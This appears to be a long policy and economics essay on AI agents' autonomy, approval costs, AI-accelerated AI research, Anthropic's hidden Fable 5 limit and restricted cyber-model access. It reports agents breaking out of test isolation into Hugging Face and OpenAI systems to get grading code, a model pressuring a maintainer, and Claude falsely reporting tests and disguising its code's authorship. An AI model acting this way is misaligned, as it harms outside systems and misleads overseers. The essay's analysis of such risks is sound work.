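In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although they were supposedly isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. That same month, five agents gained access to OpenAI's own research computers and obtained private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, November 2026).

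Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus about unauthorized access during security tests.

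These incidents are good evidence that agents can continue a task past a boundary their developers thought was secure. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no one had to approve their move from the test into someone else's systems. The incidents also show that an ordinary setup error can break isolation, even at companies that know more about the danger than most of their customers.

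These incidents are weaker evidence about everyday coding. The agents were taking hacking tests, so they had been told to attack computers, unlike an agent fixing a billing program. The Claude models also had some reason to believe that their environment was simulated. Outsiders can't work out how often this happens because they don't know how many similar tests ended uneventfully.

In a separate case, a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute with cyber safeguards switched off, Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the institute later replayed the scenario, and that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. So belief in a simulation was probably not the main reason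 for this model's behavior in this scenario. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how they would behave if they thought the situation was real.

### The price of human approval

The obvious safeguard is to make the agent ask a person before it acts. Suppose a $250 run includes 100 actions that need approval, and each approval takes five minutes because the reviewer has to understand what the agent is doing. At $100 an hour, the 8.3 hours of review would cost $833, more than three times as much as the run.

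Whether the agent is still worth using depends on the size of the job. In both cases in the table, the run is assumed to succeed and cost $250.

| | Job that takes a person 8 hours | Job that takes a person 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of labor without an agent | $800 | $2,700 |
| Saving with an unsupervised agent | $550 | $2,450 |
| Saving with 100 approvals | –$283 | $1,617 |

The customer would do better to have a person write the code for the shorter job. On the longer job, approvals remove about a third of the saving, but the agent is still much cheaper than a person. Longer time horizons could therefore make supervision easier to afford, if the number of approvals grows more slowly than the value of the work.

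Requiring approvals also reduces the AI company's sales. If approvals take a reviewer 8.3 hours per run, that person can supervise about one run a day, which earns the company $250. Without approvals, the same person could start ten runs in the morning and earn the company $2,500. Requiring approvals would also make an overnight run stop at the first question, because the agent would have to wait for an answer.

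At 30 seconds each, 100 approvals would take 50 minutes and cost $83, but few people can judge an unfamiliar change to a large program that quickly. A better option is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending something outside the company. Five approvals of five minutes each would cost $42. Software then has to decide which five actions a person sees, and it may miss a dangerous one, especially if the danger comes from a series of steps that look routine.

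A second model could also monitor the first. If this added 10%, or $25, to the cost of the run, customers might accept it with little complaint. By the decision rule described earlier, a company acting out of self-interest is far more likely to adopt a $25 safeguard than an $833 one, even if the $833 one prevents more harm.

### What buyers want from a reliable agent

Customers don't want agents that delete their files or break into other companies' systems, so AI companies already have a commercial reason to prevent such behavior. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about confident wrong answers, and Epoch AI's results suggest plenty of unmet demand for reliability. In Tsoy's model, a provider can charge more when its product makes fewer mistakes. Some of the training that meets this demand, such as teaching an agent to stay within its instructions, should also make a catastrophe less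 likely.

This incentive works best for harms that happen often enough for buyers to notice. If an agent makes a mistake in one run out of 100, and each mistake costs the customer $5,000, the expected loss is $50 a run. A customer that makes 1,000 runs a year will see about ten of these mistakes, so it can compare suppliers and switch to one with a better record. It would pay up to $50 more per run for an agent that never made them.

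A catastrophe is different because a customer can't observe whether one supplier is less likely to cause it than another, and nearly all of the harm would fall on other people. In the invented example from earlier, a capability added a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Suppose the capability is autonomy and the company sells 10 million runs a year. Each run then has a one in 10 billion chance of causing the disaster, so its expected harm is $1,000, four times what the customer pays for the run. A customer that makes 1,000 runs a year could expect to cause the disaster once in 10 million years.

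An agent's reliability on ordinary tasks can make its rare failures worse. A manager who has read the logs of 200 runs without finding a problem will probably stop reading them, and may give the agent more access. That is sensible given the mistakes the manager can see, but if the agent has a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances, it will then have more time to act unnoticed, and perhaps more access, when those circumstances arise.

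Some buyers also want reliable agents for harmful purposes, and greater reliability makes an agent more dangerous when a customer uses it to commit a crime. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That figure covers violations in general, so it does not measure revenue from criminals.

### Limits on autonomy and limits on topics

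AI companies restrict topics much more firmly than they restrict autonomy. Ordinary customers cannot switch off Anthropic's limits on biology or on searching compiled programs for security flaws. Access to the Mythos models requires vetting, and Fable comes with a 30-day data retention rule.

Autonomy has no comparable set of rules, and customers do not have to pass a vetting process just to let an agent run overnight. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can ask for permission before they act, but the customer largely decides how often and can let them work for long stretches without asking. Anthropic limits how much customers can use its models, and the prospectus mentions that those limits may change. The limits cap the amount of work but do not require anyone to check it.

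OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar gap. The April 2025 version lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further research, outside the three areas the company tracks, and sets no threshold for it. One justification is that autonomy does harm only when combined with another skill, such as hacking, which has its own threshold. This approach works if a company can identify the dangerous skills in advance, but it offers less protection against an agent that does damage with ordinary programming skills and a customer's passwords.

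The difference in cost probably explains much of this. A filter on virology affects few customers. Requiring agents to stop for approval every hour would affect the heaviest users of coding agents, who spend up to 20 times as much as the average office user. It would give them a reason to switch to a competitor without the rule.

Limiting an agent's access may be a cheaper compromise than limiting its time. The agent can work all night on a copy of the code, without passwords or an internet connection, and a person can review the finished change before it goes into use. A single one-hour review would cost $100, compared with $833 for the approvals. This suits programming better than office work, because a program can be tested on a copy, while an agent that handles email has to send it to somebody. It also requires the isolation to hold, and it failed in the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

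## AI that does AI research

AI companies profit in two ways from models that can do AI research. Customers pay for help building their own models, and the companies' staff use the same skill to finish their next model sooner. The internal use is probably worth far more, although nobody pays for it directly.

### What the skill is worth

Much of AI research is ordinary programming, such as preparing data or finding out why a training run crashed. METR's pilot study of Fable 5 used a task of this kind. AI companies charge for this work by the token, as they do for other coding.

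Anthropic doesn't publish its revenue from AI developers. But when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it estimated that a new limit on help with building the most advanced models, the part of their work that worries it most, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If 0.03% of traffic brings in 0.03% of revenue, refusing those requests would lose Anthropic about $20 million a year. Developers of large models probably send longer and more expensive requests than most customers, but even if those requests brought in ten times as much, they would account for only 0.3% of revenue.

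Internal use is valuable because it saves time. Suppose a new model will add $20 billion to a company's annual revenue, and AI help lets the company finish it three months early. The company collects an extra $5 billion, or 250 times what Anthropic would lose on those customers in a year. These figures are invented, and some of the $5 billion would go on computing. But companies do lose business when their models fall behind. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and other companies.

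### How faster research adds risk

Faster AI research produces dangerous capabilities sooner, along with useful ones. Anthropic's models became better at hacking without being specifically trained for it, so a company that speeds up general AI progress will probably speed up progress in hacking too. That would give hospitals, banks and software companies less time to prepare.

The effect can compound because each model helps build the next. Suppose a company needs six months to build a model, and each new model cuts the time for the following one by 10%. The eighth model would take less than three months, and all eight would take about 34 months instead of 48. Real progress may be less regular, since training also needs chips and electricity, which a better model does not supply.

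Some safety tests can't speed up as much as model development. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises for Mythos 5, scientists worked with the model for 16 hours, and independent experts then graded their plans. If a full set of tests takes two months, that is a third of the time needed to build the first model in the example, but about 70% of the time needed to build the eighth. The company would have to test less or leave finished models unused while rivals caught up.

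According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The company also warns that models working on their own could do more than human reviewers can monitor.

The obvious response is to have models do safety research as well, and this has already begun. According to the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 has translated prompts for safety tests and made an agent-testing system more robust as part of its work at Anthropic.

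A model that helps test itself or a closely related model may miss flaws that the tester and the tested model share. If two reviewers each miss 10% of a model's flaws independently, only 1% of the flaws get past both. But two copies of the same model will tend to miss the same flaws, so close to 10% could get past both. A misaligned model could also overlook a flaw deliberately.

Anthropic's own examples show why someone needs to check an AI's work. The company reports that Claude falsely said it had tested something end to end, and that it once tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Anthropic presents these as shortcomings compared with human researchers, not as sabotage, but in a safety test a false report of success could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

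When Anthropic sells access to Fable 5 to other AI developers, a misaligned version could undermine their research too. Anthropic added this to its list of possible routes to harm. It judged the overall risk from misaligned actions to be very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

### "Closing the loop"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published a few days before the launch of Fable 5, describes how the company's work has changed. Staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later let coding agents edit whole files. Agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, "closing the loop", which Anthropic dates "20XX?", agents would build and train models themselves, so Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude. Researchers usually call this recursive self-improvement.

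According to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French trade-press report on the prospectus, reports that Claude writes 90% of its own code.

When researchers produce eight times as much code, their research may speed up by much less, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose they spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If coding becomes eight times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job takes about 56% as long, a speedup of 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2 times.

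A doubling is also the level at which Anthropic's safety policy treats AI-assisted research as a serious danger, and the company's view of how close it is changed within months:

- **June:** in the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI.
- **August:** in a risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Webull. It was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to register further improvement.
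- **Autumn:** in an amended prospectus, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **November 10:** in a second amendment, it said it had met the threshold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes both amendments and points out that the last decision rests on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones. The day before that decision, the company said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

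Between mid-August and late October, Anthropic gave METR, an outside organization, internal data to analyze, and METR also interviewed employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers believe that AI help accounts for much of the increase.

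That is a different measure from the threshold. If extra staff and computing power alone would have raised the pace by 40%, AI would account for a speedup of about 1.4 times, not 2. The finding is still strong evidence that research has accelerated, because METR had access to internal data and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

Mowshowitz goes further and concludes from the prospectus that closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company says it will lose to rivals without it. Closing the loop means that agents build and train the models themselves. The passages that Mills and Zinner report support a weaker claim. In them, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence, and that it expects AI to double the pace of its progress. Both could be true while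 people still direct the research. A warning to investors about what could go wrong is also weaker evidence than a stated plan. But Mowshowitz is right about the commercial pressure, because a company that doesn't use AI help will fall behind rivals that do.

### What the models can't yet do

In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Tests from later in the year show that models still do much of this work badly.

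In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new training method. It compared their ideas with a method that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

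*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reported a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

These failures contrast with Opus 5's 14-fold speedup on Anthropic's test of training another model. That test has a clear target, so an agent can try a change, measure the speed, keep the change if it helps, and repeat. To invent a method, a researcher has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment and recognize when a promising result is an accident. Models are much better at working toward a clear target than at inventing methods. Like that test, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress covers well-specified tasks.

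A company can gain a lot of speed from that kind of work alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews part of Anthropic's February risk report, raised the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI could automate all of it, and recommended that Anthropic report more evidence that could give early warning. So the Epoch and Kirgis results are good evidence that the loop had not closed, but much weaker evidence that the danger was far off.

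### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that openly sent flagged cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A paragraph in its 319-page system card also described a limit that users would not see. This limit applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's examples were systems for pretraining, infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of AI chips.

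Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less capably. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes the methods Anthropic said it could use: altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or using a version with a small amount of extra training. The user would get what looked like a normal answer from Fable 5.

The same passage confirms the 0.03% estimate and adds that the affected traffic would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent all of the affected requests and were otherwise average customers, the limit would weaken at least 30% of the answers they received. If they were larger than average, the share would be smaller. Anthropic's revised description of the limit omits the estimate.

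AI researchers noticed the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the secret loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". According to Futurism, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that filters were already interfering with its work on running models efficiently.

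Secrecy made such complaints hard to settle. An AI developer who got a poor answer could not tell whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. If the estimate was right, 3 of every 10,000 requests were affected, but customers could not tell which ones. Someone comparing two ways of training a model might have discarded the better one because of code that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

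Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so making it robust takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

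Since then, the app has told users when it sends a flagged request to Opus 4.8. Customers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they arrange for another model to answer. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which disappointed Willison, who wanted the company to drop it. Anthropic also warned that the change might cause more false positives while it improved the new filter, which would send some harmless requests to a weaker model.

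### Safety or protection from rivals

The apology addressed the secrecy but not the more basic objection that the rule protected Anthropic's business. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the hidden limit "shockingly hostile" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

*Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, objects to the rule even when users can see it. It compares Anthropic to a hypothetical Microsoft that bans developers from using Windows to build competing applications, or a Google that refuses to help people search for ways to compete with it. It argues that customers should be free to use a product for any legitimate purpose.

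The comparison works well against Anthropic's terms of service, which already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It is weaker against the safety argument because a rival AI model, unlike a rival word processor, might put lives at risk, and the harm could fall on people who never bought it.

In the revised system card, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it is uncertain how severe the risk is. It is particularly concerned about helping other developers build equally dangerous models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company argues that a filter also stops people who would ignore a ban in its terms. Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic also described the limit as a way to keep foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to speed up their own frontier models.

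The evidence suggests that Anthropic had both motives. Its February risk report, four months before the launch, covered the danger of accelerating other developers, so the company did not invent the concern in response to the protests. But Anthropic still calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of the revised system card. In the LessWrong version of *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz accepts that the motive may be partly or even mainly competitive and considers the restriction legitimate either way. He objected to the hidden changes, which the company had by then abandoned.

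Exceptions to the rule would help show whether safety or competition matters more to Anthropic. Anthropic has little safety reason to refuse a developer whose safeguards are as good as its own, but it may have a strong competitive reason to do so. Anthropic was already planning trusted access for biologists. A similar program for AI developers with strong safeguards would make the safety explanation more convincing, especially if it included direct competitors.

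The limit also does little to slow the largest rivals, because OpenAI and Google can use their own strong models as they like. Smaller companies and academic researchers depend more on buying access, so they probably lose more, even though many have too little computing power to build a frontier model.

### Different rules for customers and staff

Anthropic's researchers continued to use its best model for work that the company restricted for others. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, called this the opposite of the safe path. According to Goldman, Howard argues that the leading company still advances the frontier while others find it harder to keep up, so AI becomes more powerful and fewer people control it.

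The reasonable case for treating staff differently is that Anthropic can monitor how its employees use a model and decides which safeguards the next model will have. It can do neither at another company. This justifies the difference if the main danger is a careless developer, but much less so if the danger is the overall pace of AI development, because Anthropic's internal research contributes directly to that pace.

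Under an equal rule, staff would either do frontier research without AI or use an older model, as customers have to. To compare the costs, take the earlier example, in which the next model adds $20 billion a year in revenue. Suppose that model takes six months to develop without AI and three months with the newest model, which doubles the speed of research. Suppose also that the older model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it is without AI.

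| Restriction | Delay to the next model | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse customers' requests about frontier development | None | About $20 million a year |
| Staff use the older model for frontier research | About 16 days | About $0.9 billion per model |
| Staff use no AI for frontier research | 3 months | $5 billion per model |

Restricting customers is by far the cheapest option, so a company that cared only about profit would choose it first. If that company were worth $1 trillion, it would choose the $5 billion option only if it expected a large reduction in its own risk. Even if only a fifth of the lost revenue were profit, the $5 billion option would have to cut the chance of a disaster that destroyed the company by at least 0.1 percentage points for each model.

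Letting staff use the older model is much cheaper and would still give the company time to test the newest one before it influenced its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that the whole industry do something similar and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The table leaves out the effect on safety research. A ban that covered all research would also slow the search for flaws, so the company would probably want to exempt safety work. That exemption would be hard to define, because a better way to catch errors in a model's reasoning makes the model safer but can also make it more capable. Researchers would also have a strong incentive to describe their projects as safety work.

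It also leaves out competitors. If one company slows down alone, it may lose customers to the others for good. If they all slow down equally, each roughly keeps its place, and the main downside is that everyone's new products arrive later. Anthropic has said that it would pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. The State of Brand objects that the methods for verifying such a pause don't exist yet, so the promise doesn't really constrain the company for now.

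Internal use is harder for outsiders to check than a filter on customers' requests. Anyone with a Fable 5 account can send a request about pretraining and see whether Opus 4.8 answers. METR needed an invitation from Anthropic, company data and interviews with employees to find out how staff use the company's models.

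## Finding and exploiting software flaws

A company's security team and a criminal gang both begin by looking for a flaw in a program, checking that it is real, and working out what an intruder could do with it. The security team then writes a fix, while the gang breaks in. An AI company that blocks its models from helping with the shared steps withholds that help from both groups.

Some defenders need the later steps as well. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems, and the testers have to break in to show that a flaw matters. A working exploit also helps a team with a hundred known flaws decide which to fix first. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this overlap between attack and defense as the reason the company blocks most cyber work on its public models and lifts some of the blocks for vetted security professionals.

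### Who pays for the skill

Customers pay for flaws found and attacks prevented. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement for Mythos Preview, reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. A May 22 update to the announcement reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

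The launch partners, which give a fair idea of the market, include software makers such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. OpenAI lists US Bank and the security firm Zscaler among the participants in its own program. It has also given its cyber model to US and British government testers for evaluation. Neither company says how much it earns from cybersecurity, but the potential demand is large. Anthropic says cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, though it warns that the figure is hard to estimate. A product that prevented 1% of those losses would save its users about $5 billion a year.

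### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a blog post about the model leaked because someone had misconfigured Anthropic's publishing system. The post warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

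Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A run in which the model writes 5 million tokens would cost $625, excluding input. If the full $100 million were split evenly among about 50 organizations, it would cover the output of roughly 3,200 such runs for each organization.

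By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, reports that the company added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to the project, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

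In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a public release would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no AI company had yet developed. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 passed dual-use cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which was easier than building a safeguard precise enough to tell a defender's request from an attacker's.

Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which kept the cyber capabilities. teiss reports that both new models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. A US government order soon interrupted access to both models.

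In August, Anthropic found a way to sell Claude Mythos 5's skill at finding software flaws without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5 scans a business customer's code and lists flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

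### Who qualifies now

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security teams use its less capable models with fewer blocks. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) describes the three levels of access that replaced the two programs.

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
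| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, checking flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only | Also penetration testing, but not ransomware or physical damage | A few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Verified organizations with authority to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The fewest blocks | Jointly with the US government |

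Anthropic tested the levels with simulated multi-step attacks. The public model's safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt, and those for Defense Access blocked 46 of 50. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50 attacks, the same rate as with no safeguards. At that level, preventing these attacks depends almost entirely on vetting and monitoring. The newest model in the line, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also available only to vetted organizations.

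OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a vetting program on February 5, two months before Glasswing, when GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's strongest cyber model. On April 14, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less often when vetted users ask for help with defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward checking who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after identity checks, while Anthropic had admitted about 50 organizations.

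OpenAI was more cautious with the next model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7. The public version of GPT-5.5 kept the standard restrictions, a middle level of access relaxed them for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was the top level.

OpenAI lets approved customers use the middle level only for their own security. They may not pass the access on to their customers or build it into a product. This protects against resale to attackers, but it also rules out some of the business Anthropic started pursuing in August, when it invited security firms to build Mythos 5 into products they sell.

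### A sacrifice of sales

The April decision was arguably a sacrifice. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model with the highest scores yet on several coding tests, so software companies with no interest in hacking would have bought it. Anthropic kept it from all of them because of one skill, finding and exploiting software flaws. For every $1 billion a year that a general release would have brought in, the nine-week wait until Fable 5 cost Anthropic about $170 million in revenue.

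The credits cost Anthropic less than their stated value, because it valued them at list price but paid only for the computing. If computing came to half the list price, $100 million in credits would cost the company $50 million. Even the full $100 million is about 0.6% of its third-quarter revenue. The credits also gave the world's largest software companies a free trial, which is a sensible way to find customers.

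A delay can make sense even for a company that cares only about money. By the decision rule described earlier, a company worth $1 trillion would accept a $500 million loss to avoid a 0.05% chance that releasing the model without safeguards would destroy the company. So the delay is good evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously, but not that it would give up more than its own interest required.

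### A premium product

The launch price supports a less generous interpretation. Participants would eventually pay 2.5 times what Anthropic charged for its next model, and many of them were rich companies with a lot to lose. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way to control the most dangerous models while still selling them, and points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Access should be valuable to a security firm because it can then offer clients something that competitors without Mythos can't.

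But Anthropic stopped charging extra for restricted access in June, which a company trying to profit from scarcity would not have done. Vetted customers then paid the same per token for Mythos 5 as anyone paid for Fable 5. Claude Security scans with Mythos 5 also cost the standard token rate, with no separate fee.

Anthropic could still profit from volume, because scanning a large codebase takes many tokens and customers have to repeat the scan as the code changes. Selling to vetted customers recovers some of the revenue Anthropic would lose by blocking everyone, which makes the restriction easier to keep. Without figures for revenue and costs, nobody outside the company can say whether the vetted-customer program makes money.

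### Marketing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report cited by Machine Herald (2026). OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor and announced its own restricted model within days of the remark.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, makes a more detailed version of the criticism in the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity recalls that Anthropic offered little evidence at launch for its claim to have found thousands of serious flaws, and wonders whether the project was an overhyped marketing campaign. By November, Garrity could trace 442 CVEs (numbered public records of known flaws) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026.

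Anthropic's models also overstate the severity of the flaws they find. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

Mythos Preview does find real flaws, even if claims about its abilities are exaggerated. By May, security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic) had checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

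The 442 CVEs also exclude many of the flaws the project found, because partners can fix flaws in their own products without naming Anthropic. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by notable organizations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Other AI tools were improving at the same time, so Mythos may not account for the whole increase, but a publicity campaign alone would not produce that many disclosures.

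Anthropic probably gained a lot of publicity by announcing, alongside some of the world's best-known companies, that it had a model too dangerous to sell, though the danger could still be real. The evidence suggests that Anthropic did lose sales for a short time, then used that loss to build a new line of business. Nobody has measured whether the publicity was worth more than the lost sales.

### Does restriction slow repairs?

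Defenders outside these programs can reasonably complain that flaws in their software stay unfixed while they wait for access, and that attackers don't follow the access rules. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while about 200 organizations had Mythos Preview or were about to get it.

Public figures suggest that access to a better model is not the main obstacle to fixing flaws in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) states on its disclosure dashboard that its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November 2. The company had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after each project, and the maintainers had patched 629.

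VulnCheck calls the results "a staggering failure" and counts even fewer fixes than the dashboard, 217 compared with 629, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the lower figure covers flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The dashboard showed 421 patches at the time of Garrity's September review, so its count has risen by 208.

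VulnCheck also compares repairs with all 37,966 findings, which makes the record look worse than it is. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a finding as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers can't act on flaws that haven't been reported to them, and they have patched about 12% of those that Anthropic has reported.

The trend is still discouraging. The May figures below come from Openwall's (2026) copy of the dashboard's text, and the September figure for reports comes from Garrity's count of the ledger.

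| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | About 1,900 | 4,458 |

The number of reports grew much faster in the autumn, but maintainers kept patching about 100 flaws a month. At that rate, the November backlog would take nearly four years to clear. More than half of the reports seem to be only a couple of months old, so some fixes are probably on their way. But several maintainers had already told Anthropic in May that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

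Part of the backlog is not worth fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, often because maintainers asked for everything at once. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and went through 34. Nineteen of those were not security flaws, and six were real but minor. VulnCheck says the other nine still await a decision.

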